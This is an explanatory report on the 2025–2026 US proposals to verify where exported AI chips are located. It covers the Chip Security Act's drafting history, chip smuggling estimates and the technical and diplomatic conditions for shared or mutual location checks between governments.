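# Design choices in the 2025 US proposals for verifying the location of AI chips

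## Chip smuggling, export controls and the proposals of 2025

Location verification is any method of confirming where an AI chip is after it has been sold. AI chips are the processors, most of them designed by Nvidia, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. In 2025 members of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department all took up the idea that the American government should be able to check on chips after sale. Because exported chips sit on other governments' territory, the wording of the American texts affects whether partner governments could share in the checks or help to run them, and whether rivals could ever use the same methods on each other.

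### What an export licence does

An export licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the country and sometimes the buyer. BIS publishes a list that gives each kind of controlled item a code, the Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The exporter checks the rules for the item's code and destination, and applies to BIS if a licence is required. The application names the buyer and where the goods will go. BIS can refuse it, approve it, or approve it with conditions.

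US export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. They cover reexport, which is shipment from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use inside one foreign country. A data centre in Malaysia needs US permission to resell its Nvidia servers to a buyer in China, even if no American takes part in the deal.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip export controls since 2022. Commerce tightened them in October 2023. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia developed to comply with the earlier limits, and it lifted that restriction in July, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *Diversion and resale* (2026). By February 2026 US policy allowed sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned in *A Changing Export Control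 Landscape* (2026) that BIS would find the licence terms for those sales hard to audit once the chips were in China.

### Why BIS loses sight of a chip

A licence specifies where a chip may go but gives BIS no way to learn where it is a year later. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described two features of the trade that make this problem worse in an interview with Emily Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. First, American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American officers have few chances to stop a shipment. Second, the designer often does not sell to the final user. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and a smuggler could divert it at any of these steps.

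Many of these sales have also gone through without a licence. Until November 2026, shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore, which both figure in the largest smuggling allegations, generally needed none in practice, so BIS had no application on file with a buyer's name and address. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

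BIS has trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry, disclosures by companies that have found their own violations, and end-use checks, in which officials visit the buyer abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The Justice Department has brought several indictments, so Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* goes too far in calling a crackdown "almost impossible" with the resources BIS has. Feldgoise pointed out that the realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, since no enforcement agency could stop every shipment.

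Limited funding is part of the enforcement problem. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the profits from just three reported smuggling cases at about $140 million. BIS's annual budget for export enforcement was about $55 million. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for fiscal 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Congress approved a 23 percent increase. That would bring the total to roughly $235 million.

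The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to establish where chips are. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody outside the company could say whether the other 50,000 were in China, in a warehouse or somewhere else. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

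### How many chips

Tavenner's interview opens with an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure very probably comes from Epoch AI, whose study of April 2026 gives a median of 466,000 chips for those two years. The likeliest rival as a source is an estimate of 452,000 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, but that number counts "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, and Zakaria's count of actual chips is lower. The published estimates look like this, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

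| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

These are relatives more than independent checks. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward into 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

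Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first collected all public allegations, from indictments and the press, that chips had left legitimate channels, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into its headline estimate of about 660,000.

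Epoch AI's estimate is weakest where it scales up from detected cases to a total. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent, a range based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The evidence on chips does not establish the detection rate, and the estimated total depends heavily on it. Two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for about nine tenths of the alleged computing power being scaled up. In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a pass-through company that was sending them on to China, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. Most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list have yet to be proven in court.

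Even so, the publicly alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made at home, and Epoch AI's median estimate would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. CNAS also found signs of a busy market in late 2024. Its search of three Chinese online marketplaces turned up 132 listings for controlled chips, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy. Sellers told reporters that they used shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

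These totals exclude computing power that Chinese firms rent in data centres outside China. Renting was generally legal during the period, and it does not require moving chips across a border, so a location check would find them where they are supposed to be.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a cosponsor of the House bill.

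If enacted, the bill's main provision would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require that covered chips, which the bill defines by export control code, have a "chip security mechanism" before they go abroad. The bill uses that term for a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. Chip companies would have nothing to comply with until Commerce issued its requirements.

The bill opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that creates no duties but indicates what the sponsors wanted. They argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, so that more foreign partners could receive larger shipments with less delay. On that view, buyers abroad accept the checks in return for easier access to American chips.

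A draft substitute, which is a full replacement for a bill's text, followed in July 2025. A draft amendment of August 2025 would have attached the Act to that year's defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Members often attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one almost every year. The Act did not become law that way and was still a separate bill when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

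Committee members presented the vote as carrying out White House policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement that day, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill directly supported the administration's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed the bill that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

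Foster has since disputed that last word. In an MIT Technology Review interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill asks. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so Foster is the only source for the claim. It is consistent with Nvidia's announcement in December 2025 of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in.

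The committee's text gives Commerce more time than Cotton's original did. The main requirement would be due one year after enactment, rather than 180 days as in the 2025 bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) by Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience. Further amendments date from June 2026, the same month the House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defence bill (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026).

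### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its programme for AI policy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). One of its recommendations on export control enforcement is that the Commerce Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council lead an effort with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". The stated purpose is to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern.

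The recommendation is only to "explore" location verification, so an office can carry it out in full by holding meetings and writing a memo. The plan sets no deadline for this and does not choose a technique. Its mention of existing features suggests that the drafters believed some chips could already do part of the job. The plan also binds nobody outside the government. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), described its contents as "nonbinding policy goals".

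Readers at the time thought the AI Action Plan recommended more than it did. The newsletter Interconnect wrote in *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* that the administration was "finally taking this route" to close the smuggling loophole. Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, said at the March 2026 vote that the Chip Security Act advanced the plan "by implementing location verification". The plan gave the sponsors political cover, since they could present a mandate as the president's own idea, but it recommended much less than a mandate.

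Interconnect also pointed out that the plan did not cover cloud services, so the operator of a large cluster in Malaysia could still legally rent its chips to customers whom Washington would not allow to buy them.

The plan's next, less well-known recommendation is that Commerce work with the intelligence agencies to enforce chip controls worldwide, and that it increase end-use monitoring in countries where diversion is likely, especially those where BIS has no officer of its own. This conventional remedy relies on more people and better information and requires no change to any chip.

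### What officials said and did in 2025

The Commerce Department's main public act of the spring was to drop the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and it would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. At the same time, BIS published guidance for exporters on how to recognise customers who might be diverting chips. The guidance explained how BIS reads the existing rules and did not ask anyone to check where a chip was after delivery.

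In an August interview, Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Bloomberg that there was discussion of software or physical changes to the chips that would allow better location tracking, and noted that the Action Plan had explicitly included the subject. This was the clearest public sign in 2025 that the White House was thinking about altering the hardware, though Kratsios did not describe any decision to do so.

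A week later, on 13 August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities were already secretly placing location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted to China, according to two people with direct knowledge. People in the server trade said they knew of trackers, usually hidden in the packaging, in Dell and Supermicro shipments containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used them.

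Investigators use the trackers in criminal and export cases, placing them on shipments already under suspicion without the buyer's knowledge or consent. A tracker follows the packaging, so it stops showing where the servers are once someone unpacks them and throws the box away. A location verification scheme under the Chip Security Act would instead cover chips as a class, openly and for as long as they were in use. The reports about the trackers still showed that the government considered the gap in its knowledge serious enough to fill covertly, and they gave foreign buyers a reason to wonder what else might be hidden in shipments of American servers.

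### What BIS has issued since

BIS could have acted without Congress. In June 2025, CNAS suggested that the bureau use its ordinary licensing powers to require owners abroad, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that the chips were not in China. No published rule has done this. The rule of 19 November 2026 is the most important one on AI chips since the administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's summary lists four main changes in it, none of which requires location verification.

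The bureau chose to target rented computing power. It now requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) announced that it had issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also wrote it. Sixteen months earlier, the Action Plan had asked three offices, including the National Security Council, to explore location verification.

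The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise it. Individual licences are harder to judge because BIS keeps their terms confidential, and some could include a condition about reporting location without outsiders knowing. Specialists were still treating location verification as a proposal in autumn 2026. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise and two colleagues advised regulators on what to do if policymakers decide to pursue it. They thought it would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but that its shortcomings had received too little attention.

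### The texts and where they stand

| Date | Text | Stage reached | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2025 | S. 1705, Chip Security Act (Cotton) | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee | None unless enacted |
| May 2025 | H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act (Huizenga) | Referred to the House Foreign Affairs Committee | None unless enacted |
| July 2025 | Draft substitute for the Act | Draft | None |
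| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Published by the White House | Non-binding recommendation |
| August 2025 | Draft amendment to the defence bill | Draft | None |
| 26 March 2026 | Revised H.R. 3447 | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42 to 0 | None unless enacted |
| June 2026 | Amendments to the Act | Proposed while the fiscal 2027 defence bill was moving through the House | None unless enacted |
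| 19 November 2026 | BIS interim final rule on remote access and chip exports | In force, open for comment | Binding, with no location check among its main changes |

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still not law, and its best chance of passing was as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October, according to Zack Cooper and Noah Burke of the American Enterprise Institute in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In November the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. Negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on a single text, which Rehman expected them to release in December.

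If they leave the Act out, Congress will have little time to pass it separately. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and every unpassed bill lapses with it, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the Act and take it back through committee. If they put it in and keep the committee's deadline, Commerce would have until about December 2027 to impose the main requirement. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to show it before connecting.

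## What joint use by several governments would require

Governments could cooperate on location checks in several ways, some of which would require much more legal and technical work than others.

A common proposal is ping-based location verification. A landmark server, a server at a known place, sends a timed message to a chip. The chip signs its reply with a device key, a secret stored inside it, and the signature identifies the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

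### Three levels of joint use

In allied use, the United States runs the checks and shares the results or benefits with partner governments. A partner might hear that servers have gone missing from a data centre on its territory, or its companies might get licences faster.

To run the checks jointly, several governments would have to agree on who operates the landmark servers, who keeps the list of device keys and what happens when a chip fails to respond.

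In mutual verification, rival governments check each other's chips, and each can trust the results even if it assumes the other would cheat if it could.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security. A "Prover" tries to show that it is following the rules, and a "Verifier" checks whether it is. In allied use the United States is always the Verifier, while in mutual verification each government is both Prover and Verifier.

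A scheme that works well for allies can be useless between rivals. If Nvidia ran the landmark servers, kept the device keys on file and reported to BIS on the chips in Malaysia, Malaysian officials could reasonably act on what BIS passed on to them. If China and the United States used the same arrangement to check each other, China would have to rely on a rival government and its main supplier for information about chips in American data centres.

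Even with a second set of landmark servers in Beijing, China would still have to trust Nvidia not to make the chips give false replies, because a chip's vendor normally decides which firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) the chip will accept.

### Five conditions

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) defines verification as the process of confirming whether actors comply with agreed rules. Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with limits on the development of powerful AI, and smuggling is a side issue. Location still matters for enforcing those limits, because a government cannot monitor chips that it cannot find. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven included a registry of chip locations.

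The research points to five conditions for joint use:

| Condition | Meaning | Allied use | Joint operation | Mutual verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checking | Another government can check the result itself | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Reciprocity | The rule binds chips on both sides | Not needed | Depends on whose chips the scheme covers | Needed |
| Limited disclosure | The checker learns only what the parties agreed | Needed | Needed | Needed, even against a hostile checker |
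| Shared control | No party can change or stop the scheme alone | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Room for other claims | The parties can add claims other than location | Not needed | Not needed | Needed if the agreement covers how chips are used |

### Independent checking

A government can check a chip's location itself if it can send its own message and tell from the reply which chip answered. To trust the reply, it needs to know that the chip's device key is genuine and that nobody has copied it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

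Researchers doubt that today's chips protect their keys well enough for use between rival governments. Baker and colleagues describe several cases of individuals with small budgets defeating the hardware security of leading companies. Intel counts 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A smuggler has to break the protection cheaply enough to make a profit, but a government doesn't. Protection good enough for catching smugglers may therefore fail against a state.

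Rival governments would also have to consider whether the manufacturer had hidden functions in the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no known way to inspect a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, since it has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Taking apart a sample would not prove that the remaining chips were the same. China could not rule out a hidden function in an Nvidia chip, nor could the United States in a Huawei one.

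The two sides could get around this by relying less on the chip. They could build simple monitoring devices together and attach them to the AI hardware. They could also send inspectors to count chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think governments could do immediately if they granted each other access.

Not every government would need to check compliance itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to catch Chinese violations of an agreement, and on China to catch American ones, because each would have a strong interest in doing so. The United States and China would still have to check each other.

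### Reciprocity

Governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, because they could fall behind. A location rule that applied only to exported American chips would not let a foreign government check any chips inside the United States.

An ally that buys chips may accept location checks in exchange for easier access to them, which is the bargain the sponsors of the Chip Security Act had in mind. Joint operation is less clear-cut. Two governments could apply a shared scheme only to chips in other countries. But if the scheme covered data centres in both their territories, exempting one side's would be hard to defend.

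A rule shared by rival governments has to cover both sides' chips, including undeclared ones. A chip that has no device key, or that never connects to a landmark server, goes undetected. Harack and colleagues note more generally that a state can easily show that something exists but has trouble proving that it has no hidden facility.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail if dangerous AI came to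 need less computing power.

### Limited disclosure

Checks can reveal more than the parties intended, and a state that expects this may refuse them. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would learn how his security apparatus worked and use that against him.

The locations of AI chips may themselves be secret, since a military that depends on the chips will not want a rival to know where they all are. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and they consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. The verification method can also be deliberately imprecise. On-chip checks might reveal only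 a chip's general location, which Scher and Thiergart consider an advantage.

Harack and colleagues suggest something more unusual for military chips, which they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect a small data centre built into a shipping container, and its owner could then move it anywhere. The other side would stay in digital contact with the container and receive evidence that nobody had opened it, without learning where it was. This is almost the reverse of an anti-smuggling check, which is meant to establish where chips are.

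Allies also need limits on disclosure, though less strict ones. A data centre in Malaysia holds its customers' data and business secrets, and neither the operator nor the Malaysian government has reason to hand these over to prove that the servers are still there.

### Shared control

If several governments run a verification system jointly or use it to check each other, no single government should be able to change the rules or switch off the checks while the others remain bound. Harack and colleagues examine this problem for licensing systems, in which a chip needs regular permission to keep running at full capacity. Either the state being checked or the state doing the checking could run the system, or several parties could each hold part of the key.

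If the key is split among five parties and all of them must approve each licence, any one of them can block it, and licensing would end altogether if one party's key were destroyed. Requiring only three approvals would remove that veto, but three governments could then outvote the other two.

If one government stopped a scheme that only checks location, the others would lose information, whereas stopping a licensing system could shut down their data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore advise extra caution with tools that enforce rules as well as verify compliance, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

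It is less clear how hard it should be to leave. Any scheme has to plan for a state quitting and seizing the equipment on its territory. A state may be more willing to join if it can leave without losing the use of its chips, but an agreement that states can leave with little loss is also easier to break. States can share control and still have a right to withdraw, as long as no state can stay in and change the terms for everyone else.

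The governments would also have to decide who does the checking. An international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might look more impartial than a national office. Baker and colleagues warn that it could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the powers of such a body, and the division of power between nations, to future research.

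### Room for other claims

A chip's location does not reveal what the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four tasks:

- confirm that the declared uses of chips are accurate;
- confirm that the models, data and code involved meet the rules;
- confirm that known data centres have no undeclared uses;
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres.

Location checks mainly help detect diversion. An agreement that only sought to prevent diversion could rely on them alone, but one that limited the training of powerful models would need other measures too.

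A chip that can sign a reply to a landmark server might also sign a statement about the software it is running or the model it has produced. Baker and colleagues argue that the infrastructure for testing such statements could stay the same whatever rule the parties adopted. Lawfare describes a small demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data without revealing that data to each other. The result is encouraging for privacy, but the participants were cooperating, so it is weak evidence that the method would work between rivals.

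People disagree about whether governments should be able to reprogram the hardware as they agree on new rules. Ammann favours this in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. A country that hosts American chips might prefer a check that can do only one thing, because it would then know what it had accepted. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

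### Three test cases

The levels are easier to compare in particular cases:

- **Malaysia.** A company in Malaysia runs a data centre full of Nvidia servers. The United States checks that they are still there, and both governments receive the result. This is allied use. In a variant, a Malaysian regulator would do the checking and BIS would accept its certificate. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification and point to similar arrangements in civil aviation. Governments that do the checking tend to prefer direct access, which gives them more reliable information.
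- **The United States and the European Union.** The two run landmark servers together and agree on who holds the keys and records. This is joint operation. They broadly trust each other, but European governments would want protection for company secrets and against sudden changes in American policy. They also have something to bargain with, since the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.
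- **The United States and China.** Each checks the other's chips, including those designed by Nvidia and Huawei. This is mutual verification, and it is the case that Scher and Thiergart invite readers to keep in mind. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the purpose as letting both countries pace automated AI development without naive trust.

### Three verdicts on a clause

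A clause in an American bill can rule out joint use by forbidding something that joint use needs. It can leave joint use open by not addressing it. It can also provide for joint use by including something that supports it, such as authority to share results with other governments.

The verdict can differ between levels. For example, a clause that let the Commerce Department share location results only with allies would provide for the Malaysian case, leave joint operation with the EU open and rule out exchanging results with China.

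"Leaves open" describes only a statute's wording. Where the statute doesn't address a point, Commerce may settle it when it writes the detailed requirements, and its choices could favour joint use or make it impractical.

### Legal and technical bars

Congress can repeal a legal bar to joint use, and BIS can amend one that exists only in its own regulations. A technical bar is harder to remove because it stays in the chips already sold. If a chip accepts messages only from servers that one government has approved, changing the law does not make it accept messages from other servers.

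How easily the security standard can be raised later depends on which part of the system has to change. Governments can add landmark servers at any time. A vendor can change some of a chip's behaviour through a firmware update, if the chip's owner installs it. Flaws in the hardware usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

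Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer the power to approve a chip's firmware from the vendor to another party by revoking the old cryptographic keys. If a chip's designers had allowed for this, the chip could move from a national scheme to a joint one. Otherwise, the move might have to wait until the chip was replaced. Harack and colleagues expect new features built into chips to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. Separate devices attached to existing equipment might take as little as several months of focused work.

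Technical choices can also outlast the law that required them. If Congress required device keys and later dropped the requirement, a future agreement between governments could still use the keys already in chips.

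## Which kinds of location check the proposals accept

The Chip Security Act would leave the Commerce Department to choose how to check where chips are. The choice matters to other governments because a partner government could time a chip's reply to a message itself, but can do little with a company's statement that its chips are where they should be. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the drafters rewrote the list of acceptable checks and changed what a check must establish.

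### From any mechanism to a list of four

The bill that Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 defined a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". This definition does not mention location, and a padlock on a server cabinet would fit it. But the bill's main requirement was that every covered chip would need mechanisms that "implement location verification" before it went abroad, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

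The May bill's verb was "outfitted with". That suits firmware, or a tag fixed to a circuit board, but nobody can outfit a chip with an inspector's visit, least of all before the chip has left the country. The draft substitute for the U.S. Senate bill, dated 15 July 2025, changed the verb to "secured by" and added four examples to the definition:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination;
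- company attestations (the July draft called them certifications), in which a company headquartered in the United States periodically confirms that it can account for all its covered chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary accepts.

The word "or" joins the items in the list, so one can be enough. Commerce decides which, as Rehman points out in criticizing the later committee text. The list is also open-ended, because the July draft introduced it with "such as, but not limited to" and the 2026 texts use "including".

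Huizenga kept the four items but widened two of them when he tried to attach the Act to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The changes would let the Secretary accept combinations of mechanisms, as well as attestations from other companies that the Secretary considers reliable.

Some descriptions of the Act still match only the first version. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law journal note published in April, presents it as a proposal for "geolocation tracking technologies". Under the later texts, Commerce could accept periodic paperwork from a large cloud company without requiring it to use any tracking technology.

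### From where a chip is to where it is not

The main requirement in the July 2025 draft was still to "implement location verification", and any mechanism other than the three the draft named had to achieve "geolocation verification with significant confidence".

By March 2026, the committee text that Rehman quotes instead required a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a product "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. The June amendment kept the new test and rewrote the fourth item on the list to match it.

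| Text | What counts as a mechanism | What the mechanism has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure | The chip's location |
| July 2025 draft | The same, with four examples | The chip's location |
| March 2026 committee text | The same, with examples | Whether the chip has illegally gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
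| June 2026 amendment | The same, with wider examples | The same, as far as Commerce's own report to Congress recommends |

The June 2026 text sets an easier test than the May 2025 bill. Suppose a company in Malaysia moves a thousand licensed chips to a partner in Indonesia without US permission. The May 2025 bill would have required the licence holder to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application. Under the June 2026 text, a mechanism could meet the main requirement by confirming that the chips had not reached China. The transfer would still break export rules, and BIS could still punish it, but the check would not have to detect it.

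The word "illegally" complicates the check because US policy has allowed some sales of the H200 to China since early 2026, so a chip found in Shenzhen may be there lawfully. To tell a smuggled H200 from a licensed one, BIS would need to compare the location result with a record of which chips were licensed for sale there. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already recommended in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that location checks be paired with a central chip registry.

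BIS once used a test that fell between the two. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes the National Validated End User status, an authorisation for approved data centre operators. The status, part of the abandoned Diffusion Rule, required applicants to be able to verify that their chips had not left the country they were meant for, and BIS named delay-based, or ping-based, checks as a possible means. A chip that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia would have failed that test, though it would pass the one in the June 2026 text.

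The change makes joint use harder. A claim that a chip is within 300 km of a particular server means the same thing in Washington, Brussels and Beijing, but a claim that it has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern depends on American export law and on a list that the American government controls. The European Union could adopt the same test as far as its own restrictions match. China could not use it, because the test treats China as a place where the chips should not be. The wording does not forbid any of the three levels of joint use, but a mechanism designed only to detect diversion under American rules would give China almost nothing to check.

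Governments of countries that host sensitive data centres may find the narrower test easier to accept, because it can give a yes or no answer without revealing which building a chip is in.

### How a ping-based check works

Of the three named methods, only ping-based verification gets its evidence from the chip. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number to sign, so nobody could have prepared the reply in advance. The server then checks that the signature belongs to the intended chip and uses the reply's delay to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance.

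The conversion uses the speed of light. A signal in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel to the chip and back, so the distance is at most half of what the signal could cover in the measured time:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a correctly signed reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away. That range includes Shenzhen and Shanghai, but the chip could also be near the server on a slow network.

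Signals travel at up to 300 km per millisecond through air or empty space, faster than through glass. A cautious operator would use that figure because no signal can travel faster.

| Round trip to Singapore | Limit in fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
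| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

Cable detours, router queues and the time the chip needs to sign all make a chip look farther away than it is, never closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. The June 2026 amendment takes this into account. Commerce could require companies to report chips that a mechanism fails to clear, but only after they have had a reasonable time to verify or repair it.

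Operators can narrow down a chip's location by putting servers nearer to it or by finding where several servers' circles overlap. IAPS considered the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export control.

Whether this precision is enough depends on the question and the location. The 300 km circle around Singapore also includes the Malaysian state of Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. That is precise enough for an American official who only wants to know that a chip is outside China. A Malaysian regulator who wants to know whether a chip is still in Malaysia would need more servers or another method. Confirming that a chip is outside China is harder when it is close to the border. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a 3-millisecond reply to a server there would not rule out China, and the operator would want a reply within about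 a millisecond.

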